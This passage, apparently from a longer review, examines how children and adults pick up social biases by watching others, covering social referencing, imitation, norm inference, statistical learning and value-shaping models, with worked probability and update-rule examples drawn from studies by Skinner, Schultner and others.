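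A woman who smiles at a toy may be revealing that she likes it or teaching the baby that it is good. Egyed, Király and Gergely (2013), in *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy*, found that 18-month-olds treated such an expression as information about the object, and expected other people to like the object too, if the woman had addressed them first. Otherwise, they treated the expression as information about her.

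Babies can keep track of another person's tastes without adopting them. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes a study by Repacholi and Gopnik in which babies preferred crackers to broccoli but saw an adult with the opposite taste. When she later asked for food, 14-month-olds gave her crackers, while 18-month-olds gave her broccoli. The older babies could have done this without understanding much about minds, just by remembering that this woman and broccoli go together.

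According to the theory of natural pedagogy, a child who watches Skinner's film should learn that the actors dislike the woman in the black shirt, but not that the woman is bad, because nobody has addressed the child. Yet many of the children adopted the actors' preference, and in the later experiments they extended it to everyone from Redvale or Blackpine. The theory associates this kind of general conclusion with being taught.

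I doubt that this refutes the theory. Csibra and Gergely accept that children also learn by overhearing and by watching without guidance, and claim only that children learn differently when an adult addresses them. Skinner and her colleagues did not compare the film with one in which the actor looks into the camera before she scowls. The experimenter also told the children directly which group each woman came from, and they may have taken this as a hint that the groups mattered. But the results do count against the stronger claim that young children need to be addressed before they form a general opinion.

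Age may resolve some of the conflict. Shneidman, Todd and Woodward (2014), in *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?*, found that 18-month-olds learned to copy unfamiliar actions better from an adult who addressed them, and not just because they paid more attention at the time. By the age of two, well before the preschool years, children no longer needed the adult to address them or even to communicate with anyone else.

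The theory also faces a more direct challenge. It rested partly on evidence that six-month-olds follow a person's gaze to an object only if the person first makes eye contact or greets them. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, showed 22 six-month-olds films of a woman who did one of several things before turning to look at a toy. The babies followed her gaze both after she looked straight at them and after she shivered with her eyes on the table, but not when she made no extra movement. Shivering communicates nothing, so it seems she only had to catch their attention.

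Szufnarowska and colleagues conclude that a central claim of natural pedagogy is false, which is a rather strong conclusion to draw from 22 babies and one-tailed tests with p-values of .022 and .027. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* reports that others have since replicated the original eye-contact effect with babies in Vanuatu, but both accounts predict an effect of eye contact. The shivering result is also about where babies look, so it doesn't show whether they generalise more from what an adult shows them deliberately.

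### Imitation

To imitate an adult, a child has to perceive what the adult does and match it to something she can do herself. She may copy only the movement, or infer the adult's goal and reach it in her own way.

Babies can imitate what they have seen after long delays. Meltzoff and Gilliam describe an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched a stranger do something new with a toy for 20 seconds. The babies weren't allowed to touch the toy, and their mothers wore blindfolds so that they couldn't influence the babies. The babies came back after a day, a week or a month, some of them to a different room. Even after a month and in a new room, they copied what they had seen. In another of Meltzoff's studies, two-thirds of 14-month-olds pressed a light panel with their foreheads a week after watching an adult do it, while none of the babies who hadn't seen the demonstration did.

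This matters for bias because a child can seldom act right away on what she sees. If a father crosses the street to avoid someone, his daughter may not face a similar choice for weeks. But remembering how to work a toy is different from retaining an attitude, so this doesn't show how long a preference learned from Skinner's film would last.

The best evidence that babies copy goals as well as movements comes from an experiment in which an adult tried to pull apart a dumbbell, but her hands kept slipping off the ends. Eighteen-month-olds who watched her gripped the ends firmly and pulled the dumbbell apart, which they had never seen anyone do, rather than copying the slipping. Other babies watched a mechanical device whose pincers slipped off the dumbbell in the same way, and they did not try to pull it apart.

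Meltzoff and Gilliam infer that babies have a primitive understanding of what people are trying to do. The comparison with the machine matters because it rules out the possibility that the dumbbell itself, or the sight of something tugging at it, suggests what to do. But the babies may still have found the machine's movements harder to translate into their own, whatever they thought about its intentions, because their hands resemble an adult's and not a pair of pincers.

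Imitation doesn't easily explain why children who watched Skinner's film preferred one woman over the other. The actors gave both women the same egg, so a child who copied them would give toys to both, perhaps scowling at one. If she had only one toy, copying the act wouldn't tell her who should get it. Imitation would produce a preference only if she copied the attitude behind the act, much as the babies with the dumbbell copied the goal. The children who scowled along with the actors may have been doing something like this, but calling it "imitation" labels the result without explaining it.

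It is also easy to confuse imitation as a way of learning a bias with imitation as a measure of that bias. When a child in Skinner's experiment used the favoured woman's word for a wooden block, she was imitating the target of the bias. Her choice of word shows whose example she preferred to follow, but not how she came to prefer it.

### Norms from a single action

Three-year-olds who watch an adult perform a new action readily conclude that this is how it ought to be done. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, found that the children do so even if the adult neither teaches them nor uses phrases such as "this is the way it goes".

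In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds saw an adult do something just once and inferred a rule, even though nothing in the adult's words or behaviour suggested one. The children objected when somebody else broke it. The researchers call children of this age "promiscuous normativists".

A child who did this with a biased film would conclude that people are supposed to be cold to the woman in the black shirt. She might then protest if someone new was nice to the woman, or be cold to the woman while privately liking her. Skinner and her colleagues didn't ask children how others should behave, so we can't tell from their results whether the children learned a norm or a preference. This matters in practice because a child who has learned a norm may drop it when she joins a different group, but she would still have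 a dislike.

### What a group does and how it reacts

*Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) tests whether three-year-olds follow what adults do or what adults approve of when the two differ. Forty-four children watched films of adults getting a toy out of a box. Four adults, one after another, used a slow and partly pointless method. A fifth then used a quicker one, and the other four either smiled and praised her, frowned and told her that she was wrong, or didn't react. The child then had a turn. There were three different boxes, so each child could start with the majority's method up to three times.

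| What the children saw | Boxes on which they began with the majority's method (of 3) |
|---|---|
| The group approved of the fifth adult | 2.91 |
| The group disapproved of her | 2.81 |
| The group did not react | 2.45 |
| Three adults acted once each, then one acted three times, with no reaction | 2.18 |

The group's approval did not make the fifth adult's method more popular. If anything, children who saw the group praise it copied the majority most often, though the three reaction conditions did not differ reliably. In the last condition, the two methods appeared equally often, to test whether children were just copying whichever method they had seen most. They still mostly followed the majority.

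With only 11 children in each condition and scores so close to the maximum, an effect of the group's reaction would have been hard to detect. The group could also praise somebody else's method without criticizing its own, so a child who saw the praise could reasonably think that both were fine and use the one that most people used. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the reactions may have changed what the children thought of the quick method without changing what they did.

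Still, the experiment suggests a limit to the influence of nonverbal signals. In Skinner's film, the actors did the same thing for both women, so children could judge only by the actors' manner. In daily life, children usually have more evidence. A teacher might smile stiffly at a pupil but help him as much as everybody else, and Turner's three-year-olds would probably have judged by the help. If the teacher instead says all the right things but never calls on him, the children see a pattern of behaviour as well as an attitude.

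### Counting what goes with what

Statistical learning requires less of a child than social referencing or imitation. She has to perceive separate events and keep some record, conscious or not, of how often they occur together.

The standard demonstration concerns speech. People don't pause between words, so a baby has to find out where one word stops and the next starts. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport proposed that babies use transitional probability, which is the chance that one syllable follows another:

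P(Y | X) = (number of times Y follows X) / (number of times X occurs).

Researchers played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four invented words, such as "golabu" and "bidaku", in random order and without pauses. Within a word, the same syllable always came next, so "la" followed "go" with a probability of 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so the probability of a particular next syllable fell to about one-third. Nothing else marked the word boundaries. Afterwards the babies listened slightly longer, by less than a second on average, to sequences that spanned a boundary than to the words themselves, evidently because they had noticed that those sequences were less familiar. Language models also learn from word statistics, though far more complicated ones.

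The same formula applies to shirts and scowls in Skinner's film. In a version where the actors are cold to the woman in black, the probability of a scowl is 1 given the black shirt and 0 given the dark red shirt. A child who tracked these probabilities could come to dislike black shirts, and strangers who wear them, without thinking about the actors' minds. If children learn from the film this way, they should form a weaker preference when the actors' behavior is less consistent, and four scowls from one actor should have the same effect as one scowl from each of four actors.

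A pure tally explains other experiments poorly. In Lu and Lane's slideshows, unkindness went with the Flurps every time but with the main character only half the time, so a tally should have turned children against the Flurps, but the children turned against the main character instead. The Polish children likewise blamed the cold man rather than the man he was talking to, even though coldness occurred equally often with both men. Children seem to care who produces the behaviour. A tally could allow for this by giving more weight to the person whose face shows the emotion, but then it would no longer predict the result of Skinner's film so easily.

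### Inferring a preference from a sample

Children can also use frequencies to reason about a person. Suppose that somebody takes five toys out of a box and all five are red. Whether this reveals anything about her depends on the rest of the box. If only 18 percent of the toys are red, the probability of drawing five red ones at random is

0.18⁵ ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,300. If every toy is red, the probability is 1, and the draw is no evidence that she likes red.

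We can work out how much a child should learn from this by comparing a person who draws at random with one who wants red toys and always takes them. The second person draws five red toys with probability 1 from any box that contains at least five. Dividing 1 by the probability of drawing five red toys at random gives the strength of the evidence for a preference.

| Red toys in the box | Probability of five red toys at random | Evidence for a preference over chance |
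|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.0002 | about 5,300 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 32 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 to 1 |

A child who starts out 10 percent sure that this person prefers red should be almost certain after the first box, about 78 percent sure after the second, and still 10 percent sure after the third. These figures assume a box so large that removing a toy doesn't change the proportions. In a box of 38 toys with seven red ones, the probability of drawing five red toys at random is only about 0.00004, which makes the case for a preference even stronger.

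Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman reported in 2010 that preschoolers and 20-month-olds use statistical evidence to infer preferences. The children saw someone remove five toys of one type from a container. They inferred that she preferred that type when it was scarce in the container, but not when it was plentiful. Her consistency, the time she spent with the toys and her cheerful attention to them were not enough to persuade the children. The children were sensitive to how unlikely her selection would have been by chance, though they surely didn't calculate the probability. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar structure.

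The method is limited because a draw that isn't random doesn't necessarily show a preference. The person may be collecting red toys for a friend, or clearing out the ones she can't stand. Even if the child correctly learns that this woman likes red toys and can give her one, as the older babies did with broccoli, the calculation doesn't make the child want a red toy herself.

Similar reasoning can take her one step further in Skinner's film. Suppose that each actor's taste is purely personal, and as likely to favour one woman as the other. Two actors will then agree half the time. If one of the women has done something to deserve a scowl, they will always agree. Their agreement therefore favours the explanation that she deserved it, but only by 2 to 1. With n actors the figure is

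2ⁿ⁻¹ to 1,

which comes to 16 to 1 for five actors and more than 500 to 1 for ten.

Adults who share a prejudice will also agree, so a child can't tell from their agreement whether the target did something wrong or the adults learned the same bias from the same place. If she treats them as independent witnesses, she will wrongly conclude that the target is at fault, and she will be more certain the more common the prejudice is. She can make this mistake without being careless or unkind. When ten adults are wrong in the same way, a child who reasons well about their reactions will be misled more than one who doesn't notice them.

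Preschoolers weigh how often an action works against who performs it. In *Group conquers efficacy*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2019) gave 144 Chinese children a music box with two buttons. The children belonged to a blue or a yellow team and watched two demonstrators press one button each, four times. One button worked all four times and the other worked twice. When both demonstrators were on the child's own team, 71 percent of four-year-olds and 88 percent of six-year-olds chose the more reliable button, so both ages could use the frequencies. But when the other team's demonstrator had pressed the more reliable button, 75 percent of the six-year-olds chose the less reliable one that their own teammate had pressed. The four-year-olds split about evenly.

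A film with an actor from another team should therefore have less effect, especially on six-year-olds. The Polish study found no such difference, but the actor's manner had no overall effect in that study, so there was no overall effect for team membership to change. Li and colleagues tested only 24 children of each age in each condition, and pressing the wrong button had no consequence, because the researchers secretly made the music box play whichever button the child chose.

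### What the preschool results need

To produce Skinner's results, a child must notice that one woman is treated warmly and the other coldly, and evaluate them differently. This is social referencing in the broad sense, with the child learning about a person instead of a toy. Copying what the actors did with the eggs would not have produced the preference. The child doesn't need to understand anything as complicated as a teacher's expectations or count more than a very few cases, but she does need some way to generalize from one woman in a dark red shirt to other people who wear one.

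The films leave it unclear how children go from noticing how someone is treated to preferring one person over another, because several processes can lead a four-year-old to point at the same photograph. The child may have inferred that the badly treated woman did something to deserve it, come to associate her with unpleasant faces, or concluded that people are supposed to be cold to her. Research on adults suggests another possibility, value shaping, in which seeing an actor choose a target directly raises the value the observer gives it.

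The preschooler may have learned only about the relationship between the actors and the woman. *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions* reports that 12-month-olds who saw one puppet imitate another expected the imitator to respond when the puppet it had copied was upset, but not when someone new was. They had apparently learned that the two were connected, not that the imitator was kind. If the preschooler understood the film in the same way, she would know that these actors and this woman don't get on, but she would have no obvious reason to dislike the woman.

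The children whom Skinner and her colleagues excluded for misreading the film might help show whether children learn the bias by association or by inference. A child who can't say whom the actor preferred could still form an association, but couldn't make an inference from the actor's dislike. The effects were slightly weaker when these children were included, which suggests that noticing the preference matters, but inattention would also explain the difference.

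In a better test, the experimenter would afterwards explain that both actors had mistaken the woman in the black shirt for somebody who once stole their lunch. A child who had inferred that the woman must deserve the scowls would no longer have a reason to think so, and the child's preference should fade. If the child had only learned to associate the woman with scowling faces, the explanation should make much less difference.

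## Adult experiments that measure how an observer takes on another person's bias

A preschooler in Skinner's experiments answered about four questions, too few to show how the film changed her preference. Adults will make hundreds of nearly identical choices for a few dollars, so researchers can write competing learning rules as equations and check which one best predicts the whole series of choices. *Learning from financial rewards and punishments reduces the in-group bias* notes that this kind of modelling needs a standardised task with many trials.

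The drawback of testing adults is that, unlike four-year-olds, they know what prejudice is and may want to hide it. They can also keep track of more. Applying the results to children assumes that children learn by the same rules, which none of the adult experiments below tests. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes the nearest evidence from children, a study in which three- to five-year-olds received a plastic disc for each correct answer. The discs improved their performance only after they had watched other children receive them. So children of about the right age can come to value a neutral object by watching others, but the study doesn't show which learning rule they used.

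### Silent clips from television programmes

Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady (2009), in *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior*, took 11 popular American programmes with White and Black characters of roughly equal status. They cut ten-second clips of 30 characters, each talking to a White person, then removed the sound and cropped out the character. Twenty-three White students who had never seen the programmes rated how well the people still on screen treated the hidden character, from −3 to +3. The ratings averaged 0.16 for White characters and −0.04 for Black characters (p = .047). Other students rated transcripts of the dialogue, and their ratings also favoured White characters, 0.17 to 0.04, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .19). With only 30 characters, the two gaps are too similar to show that the bias lay in nonverbal behaviour and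 not in the words.

White students who regularly watched the more biased programmes had more pro-White scores on the Implicit Association Test (r = .28), but this might be because biased people prefer those programmes. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, with 62 and 35 White participants, in which some people watched silent clips where White characters got the friendlier treatment and others watched clips where Black characters did. The first group had more pro-White scores afterwards (p = .05 and p = .04).

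A final experiment, with 56 people, added a control group and used a different reaction-time test. The clips made viewers' associations with the favoured race more positive and left their associations with the other race roughly unchanged. In the preschool studies, by contrast, headshakes and scowls seemed to matter more than smiles. Self-reported prejudice against Black people was lower after clips that favoured Black characters (1.83, compared with 2.26 in the control group), but clips that favoured White characters did not raise it (2.22). Weisbuch and his colleagues suggest that social norms stop people from admitting to more prejudice. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the clips had not made anyone more prejudiced in the ordinary sense.

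To find out whether viewers could see the bias, the researchers told 22 other people that the clips contained a hidden pattern and asked them afterwards which race had been treated better. Even though they were looking for a pattern, only half answered correctly, the rate expected from guessing. But with 22 people, this result is still compatible with a true success rate of 70 percent.

The statistics are also a concern, because p falls between .02 and .05 in nearly all of the main tests. Real effects measured in samples this small would usually produce more widely scattered p-values, with a few much lower and a few non-significant. The political scientist Diana Mutz told Scientific American that the findings don't necessarily reflect how people respond to full programmes in context, where other influences might outweigh such a subtle one.

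Weisbuch and Pauker (2011), in *The Nonverbal Transmission of Intergroup Bias*, call the process "bias contagion" and write of observers being infected. The metaphor describes the outcome but not the mechanism. The 2009 paper favours evaluative conditioning as the mechanism, in which people come to like or dislike something neutral because it keeps appearing with something they already like or dislike, as in the tally of shirts and scowls described earlier. According to Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, whether this works on people who haven't noticed the pairings is still a core question in that field.

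### Whether exposure changes behaviour

A shift of a few hundredths of a second in a sorting task matters mainly if people then treat someone differently. Meyers, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Contagion Across Racial Group Boundaries*, tested this with 91 Asian and Pacific Islander students, who watched 54 silent clips of White and Black characters and so shared a race with neither group. In both conditions, half of the clips showed White characters being friendly to one another. In the other half, White characters were cold to Black characters in one condition and friendly to them in the other. Each student then had a filmed conversation with a Black or White experimenter, which began with introductions and moved on to the legal drinking age and reverse discrimination. Judges who could see only the student rated how friendly he or she looked.

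The reaction-time result held up. Students who had seen the biased clips had more pro-White scores (0.28, compared with 0.12, p = .031). Meyers and her colleagues found no detectable overall effect of the clips on friendliness (p = .55) or smiling (p = .80). When the conversation turned to reverse discrimination, students who had seen the biased clips were somewhat less friendly than the others (0.99, compared with 1.43 on a scale from −4 to +4), but the difference just missed significance (p = .056). They also smiled less during this part than during the rest of the conversation, but they didn't smile reliably less than the control group on any topic.

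Most importantly, these effects did not depend on whether the experimenter was Black or White. The students had watched White people being colder to Black people than to one another, but they did not reproduce that difference. Meyers and her colleagues propose that the clips taught the students that conversations between people of different races tend to be tense. Evaluative conditioning should have made them colder to Black partners in particular. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of that kind.

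Here, as with the preschool films, the observer may be learning a norm rather than a preference. Meyers and her colleagues cite studies by Lamer and colleagues in which children who saw nonverbal gender bias became more likely to think that people in general look down on masculine girls, though the children's own attitudes didn't change.

### Crediting the target

Allison Skinner (now Skinner-Dorkenoo), who led the preschool experiments, also ran three studies with Sylvia Perry that did not use a forced choice. More than 1,000 adults watched silent videos in which people treated a man either warmly or coldly. Each viewer saw only one version, and the man behaved identically in both. Skinner-Dorkenoo reports in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that viewers who saw the warm version liked him better.

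Skinner and Perry also asked the viewers why they liked or disliked the man. Most said it was because of how he behaved, and that the way others treated him had not influenced them. His behaviour was the same for each group, so it can't explain the difference between them, and these viewers had clearly misattributed their attitudes.

Some viewers may have known that they had followed the crowd and been too embarrassed to admit it. But we would expect the same answer from viewers who saw people frown at a man behaving neutrally and sincerely believed that he had seemed a bit off. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher needs a task in which the target's behaviour can be counted, so that a false belief about it produces a wrong number.

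### Three ways to learn from another person's choice

An observer can use another person's choice in at least three ways. She can let it influence only her next decision, which psychologists call decision biasing. She can use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what the actor wants, keep that estimate separate from her own tastes, and consult it when she decides. Or she can treat the choice as a small reward to herself, which is called value shaping.

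Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, compared the three. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, one of which won points more often. Between turns, they saw another player's choices but not what that player won. The other player was really a computer program that picked the better symbol either 80 or 20 percent of the time.

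The trick was to let people make several choices in a row after a demonstration. If a demonstration only nudges the next decision, its influence should fade by the second one. It didn't fade in the way that decision biasing predicts. Inverse reinforcement learning could also produce a lasting influence, but value shaping fitted the data better, both in the two original experiments (24 and 44 people) and in a reanalysis of another team's data from 302 people. In value shaping, seeing the other player choose option d changes the observer's value for it, Q(d), as follows:

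new Q(d) = Q(d) + αᵢ[1 − Q(d)],

where αᵢ says how much weight she gives to other people's choices. The choice counts as a win, whether or not the player won anything.

People followed the other player selectively. In the two original experiments, when that player was usually wrong, a rule that ignored the player fitted people's choices best. Participants could not see the player's winnings, so Najar and colleagues suggest that people came to trust a player who agreed with them. This would be troubling if it applied to social groups, because a person who already leaned towards one group would learn the most from actors with the same leaning.

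Najar and colleagues also caution that nobody asked the participants to predict the other player, and that people do seem to infer someone's preferences when a task requires it. For example, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* compares simple reinforcement with inference in a bargaining game, and argues that adults acquire a dislike of unequal offers by learning another person's preferences. Value shaping is therefore one of the ways people learn from others, probably when they have their own winnings to attend to and the other player matters less to the task. Programmers can also build it into artificial learners. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), learners in a simulated navigation task get a bonus for moves they have seen an expert make.

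### Watching someone play favourites

Schultner, Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission of social bias through observational learning*, extended research on value shaping from symbols to groups of people. They ran six studies with 1,550 adults, after excluding 288 others, mostly for failing attention checks.

The actors were participants in an earlier experiment. They had read a flattering description of one group and an unflattering description of another, based on American stereotypes of White and Black people but attached to neutral labels. They then played a game of 160 rounds. In each, the actor picked one of two players, one from each group, and the chosen player either shared a point or didn't. There were four fixed pairs:

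| Pair | Favourably described player shares | Unfavourably described player shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 30% | 70% |

Both groups therefore shared half the time on average. The actors learned which individuals were generous, but on the whole they still preferred the group with the better description.

Each observer watched one actor's game, including the players' responses, without seeing either description. The observer then made up to 96 choices between the same players for a cash bonus, with no further feedback. The players were cartoon avatars and the actor appeared only as a series of choices, so the bias in this task passed from actor to observer without nonverbal signals such as facial expressions or tone of voice.

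Observers did pick up the actors' bias. In the first study, 290 students learned who shared, and they also favoured the group that the actors tended to favour. Observers of more biased actors were more biased themselves (r = .29). The average effect was tiny, with 53 percent of choices going to the favoured group, and it was the same in a second study with 114 people recruited online. But the actors had little bias to pass on. They had picked that group only about 54 or 55 percent of the time, and many had no bias or the opposite one. The third study used only actors with above-median bias, who picked the favoured group 63 percent of the time on average. Their 140 observers chose it 61 percent of the time.

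In the first three studies, observers saw only the chosen player's response. When an actor avoided a group, observers saw less of that group's good behaviour, so they might have become biased because their sample was incomplete. In the fourth study, with 339 people, half of the observers saw what both players did in every round. They still picked up the bias, and the amount did not differ significantly from that of the other half (p = .70). This is probably the most informative result of the six studies, because these observers had all the evidence they needed to see that the groups were equally generous.

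Schultner and colleagues also conclude that observers learned about groups and not only individuals, "consistent with the formation of a prejudice", but the evidence for this is weaker. In the first study, a model that updated the value of a whole group fitted only slightly better than one that updated individuals, with relative weights of 57 and 43 percent. The experiments with children give stronger evidence on this point, because Skinner's preschoolers met a new member of a group and Schultner's observers never did.

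### The update rule

The model that fitted best combines learning from the players with learning from the actor:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(R − Q(t)) + κ(A − Q(t)).

Q(t) is the value that the observer gives a player or group after round t. With the numbers used here, it roughly estimates how often they share. R is the response, 1 if the player shared and 0 if not. A is the actor's choice, 1 if the actor picked that player and 0 if not. The differences R − Q and A − Q are prediction errors, the gaps between what happened and what the observer expected. The learning rates α and κ set how far each error moves the value. If κ is 0, the observer learns only from whether players share. The researchers' best version also used separate values of α for good and bad surprises, but the following example uses a single α.

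Suppose both values start at 0.5, with α = 0.10 and κ = 0.05. The actor picks the blue player over the green one, and the observer sees that both would have shared. Blue's value rises to 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575. Green's rises only to 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.525, because the actor passed it over. The observer now values blue more than green, even though the two players behaved identically.

Over many rounds the values settle where the upward and downward pushes cancel out. Say that both groups share half the time, the actor picks blue 63 percent of the time, and α is twice κ, as Schultner and colleagues roughly found in the first study. For blue,

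2κ(0.5 − Q) + κ(0.63 − Q) = 0, so Q = (2 × 0.5 + 0.63)/3 ≈ 0.54.

For green, which the actor picks 37 percent of the time, Q ≈ 0.46. If the actor picks blue with probability p, the gap between the groups is

κ/(α + κ) × (2p − 1).

Watching more rounds doesn't close this gap. An observer would end up with the same average values even after 10,000 rounds, because each round includes another misleading choice as well as accurate feedback.

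| Actor picks blue | Value of blue | Value of green |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 63% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Blue ends up with the higher value however one codes the actor's choice, but the exact numbers depend on the coding. In the version that worked best for Najar and colleagues, the value of an unchosen option moves towards −1 instead of 0, which would double the gap.

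A gap of 0.09 may look harmless, but choices can magnify it. The model turns values into choices with the same S-shaped function that a reward model uses to turn scores into preferences:

P(choose blue) = σ(B × (Q of blue − Q of green)),

where B says how sharply the observer responds to small differences. A B of 5, picked here only for illustration, turns 0.54 and 0.46 into choosing blue about 61 percent of the time.

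### What observers notice

The observer's value is a single running number that does not separate what came from the players from what came from the actor. If she uses that number when asked how often blue players shared, her answer will be too high.

Observers made this mistake when Schultner and colleagues asked them to estimate each player's sharing rate. In the first study, they rated the favoured group about 3.5 percentage points higher, although the groups were equal. In the third study, where the actors were more biased, the error grew to 6.6 points. That is fairly close to the gap of nearly 9 points in the worked example, and about as close as one could expect given that these observers saw only the chosen players' responses.

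The evidence suggests that people fail to trace their own preference back to the actor, and that this can happen even after they see that the actor is biased. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that observers were unaware of the actors' bias. In the first study, observers could report that the actor preferred generous players but not that the actor preferred a group. However, those actors had picked the favoured group only 54 percent of the time, so there was little bias to notice. In the fifth study, which used strongly biased actors, observers did notice the preference but still believed that the favoured group had shared more.

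Schultner and colleagues suggest protecting observers by alerting them to possible bias in the actor's behaviour. The fifth study suggests that noticing the bias is not enough, though nobody in that study warned the observers or told them to correct for it.

In both studies, observers' beliefs about the players' sharing predicted the observers' choices better than their beliefs about the actor did. Schultner and colleagues take this to mean that the false belief about sharing guided the choices. But people who had come to favour blue players could instead have justified their choices by remembering those players as generous.

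In the full-feedback condition, the observers saw more of the players' behaviour than the actor had. Insofar as her choices reflected the players' generosity, the observers had already counted that evidence, and the rest was the stereotype. Learning from her choices could still have seemed sensible, because the observers had no way of knowing that she had merely read an unreliable description, and outside the laboratory someone who keeps choosing blue often does know something.

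### A computer as the actor

If observers reason about what the actor knows, the effect should shrink when the actor has no knowledge. In the fifth study, 364 people watched choices that the researchers attributed either to a human actor or to the "randomly determined selections" of a computer. Both groups actually saw choices that biased humans had made.

The computer passed on the bias as well as the human did. The estimated effect was larger for the computer (1.77 versus 1.12), though the difference was not significant (p = .067). So observers can take on a bias just by seeing one group picked more often, without inferring what the chooser thinks or wants. This process is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the choices express somebody's goals.

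Schultner and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have treated the computer as if it had intentions, or they may have paid more attention to whichever player was picked, and other research has linked attention to higher valuation. A third possibility is that people stopped believing the selections were random. A fair coin tossed 160 times will give a split as lopsided as 63 to 37 percent only about once in a thousand tries, so an attentive observer could reasonably have concluded that the selections reflected something real about the players. Observers could draw this inference without attributing a mind to the computer, and the experiment can't distinguish it from plain value shaping.

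When the actor is human, observers' beliefs about the actor affect how closely they take on the actor's bias. In the sixth study, 303 people learned that their actor had scored above or below average on a reasoning test. The actor's bias predicted the observer's more closely when the actor seemed competent (a correlation of .51, compared with .30). The actors' biases ran in both directions, so this closer match did not make observers more biased on average.

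In the update rule, competence seems to raise κ. If it made κ as large as α, the values in the worked example would settle at about 0.57 and 0.44 instead of 0.54 and 0.46. Copying is efficient when the other person makes better choices than you, as *Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior* points out, and people seem to act on this. *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* found that observers prefer high-performing partners, and that observers with this preference rely more on their partner's actions. But a reasoning test doesn't measure whether someone is fair to blue players.

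In Schultner's experiment, even low-scoring actors passed on some of their bias, whereas Najar's participants seemed to ignore an unskilled player. That player was wrong four times out of five, and participants could check this against their own winnings as they played. Schultner's observers made no choices until they had finished watching.

### From a stereotype to someone who never heard it

In *Transmission of societal stereotypes to individual-level prejudice through instrumental learning*, Schultner, Stillerman and colleagues (2024) used the same sharing game to trace the actors' bias from written descriptions of two groups to the actors and then to an observer. The first group's description mentioned good jobs, honesty and low crime, and the second group's mentioned poverty, murder and dishonesty. People who read these descriptions favoured the first group, even though they had money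 at stake and could see that both groups shared equally. They started out expecting less from the second group and didn't raise their expectations enough when its members shared.

In the fifth study, 124 new people watched these games without reading the descriptions and came to prefer the same group. The researchers then tried to prevent bias in a new set of actors by telling them that the descriptions were unreliable stereotypes and that they should judge each player individually. The actors had to pass a quiz on these instructions. They were still biased, and so were the 154 observers who watched them.

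The bias weakened as it passed from actors to observers. In the researchers' statistical models, the effect of group on choices fell from 0.79 in the first set of actors to 0.32 in their observers. When the actors had been told to ignore the stereotype, it fell from 0.44 to 0.19 in their observers. Part of this drop reflects noisier learning, since observers also learned less about who was generous. But the update rule also predicts some weakening, because the players' real behaviour keeps pulling both values back towards 0.5. Schultner and colleagues suggest that such a bias could spread through a community by itself. But if it lost more than half its strength with each new person, it would soon fade unless people kept hearing the stereotype or watched many biased actors at once. Nobody has yet run the experiment with a third person in the chain.

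After the sharing game in the third study, people who had read the descriptions decided how much of their winnings to entrust to each player. They entrusted more to players who had shared more, and a player's group had no reliable effect (p = .14). They had ten options and as much time as they liked, whereas in the sharing game they had to pick one of two players within two seconds. Perhaps people can set the bias aside when they have time to think, or perhaps a quick forced choice exaggerates a preference that matters little elsewhere. These people had also been told the stereotype, so they knew what to guard against. The researchers did not give the slower task to the observers, who had never heard the stereotype.

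## Where children's biases come from in everyday life

Watching a biased actor can give an observer a new preference, but this doesn't show that most children get their racial biases that way. To judge how much everyday bias this laboratory effect could explain, we need to know how much bias children have and what else could have produced it.

### How much bias there is to explain

In *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments*, Muñoz, Enright and colleagues (2025) tested 666 American children aged four to six in Durham, Honolulu, Long Beach, New Haven and Seattle. The children were White, Black, Asian or Latine (a gender-neutral term for Latino). The researchers gave every child the same four tasks. Earlier studies had given different tasks to different children, so it was unclear whether conflicting results came from the tasks or the children.

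Children rated photographs of other children on a scale of six faces, from "really really don't like" to "really really like". They gave erasers, one at a time, to one of two pictured children. They placed a picture of themselves in a row of toy chairs, nearer to or further from another child's picture. Finally, they looked at pairs of adults and said which one was in charge. The researchers had matched the photographed children for age, attractiveness and expression.

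| Task | Bias towards own racial group, all children | White children only |
|---|---|---|
| Rating photographs | 0.12 points higher | 0.15 points higher |
| Giving erasers (50% = no bias) | 51.6% to own group | 56% to own group |
| Choosing a seat | 0.07 seats closer | 0.06 seats closer |
| Saying who is in charge | none | no reliable bias |

The first three biases are statistically reliable but very small. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.00, so if they follow a bell curve, about 55 percent of children lean towards their own group and 45 percent lean the other way.

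When the researchers analysed each group separately, only White children showed a reliable preference for their own race. Latine children gave slightly more erasers to children of other races. But there were far more White children than children of any other group, which made a small bias easier to detect among them, and the groups did not differ reliably on the ratings or the seating task.

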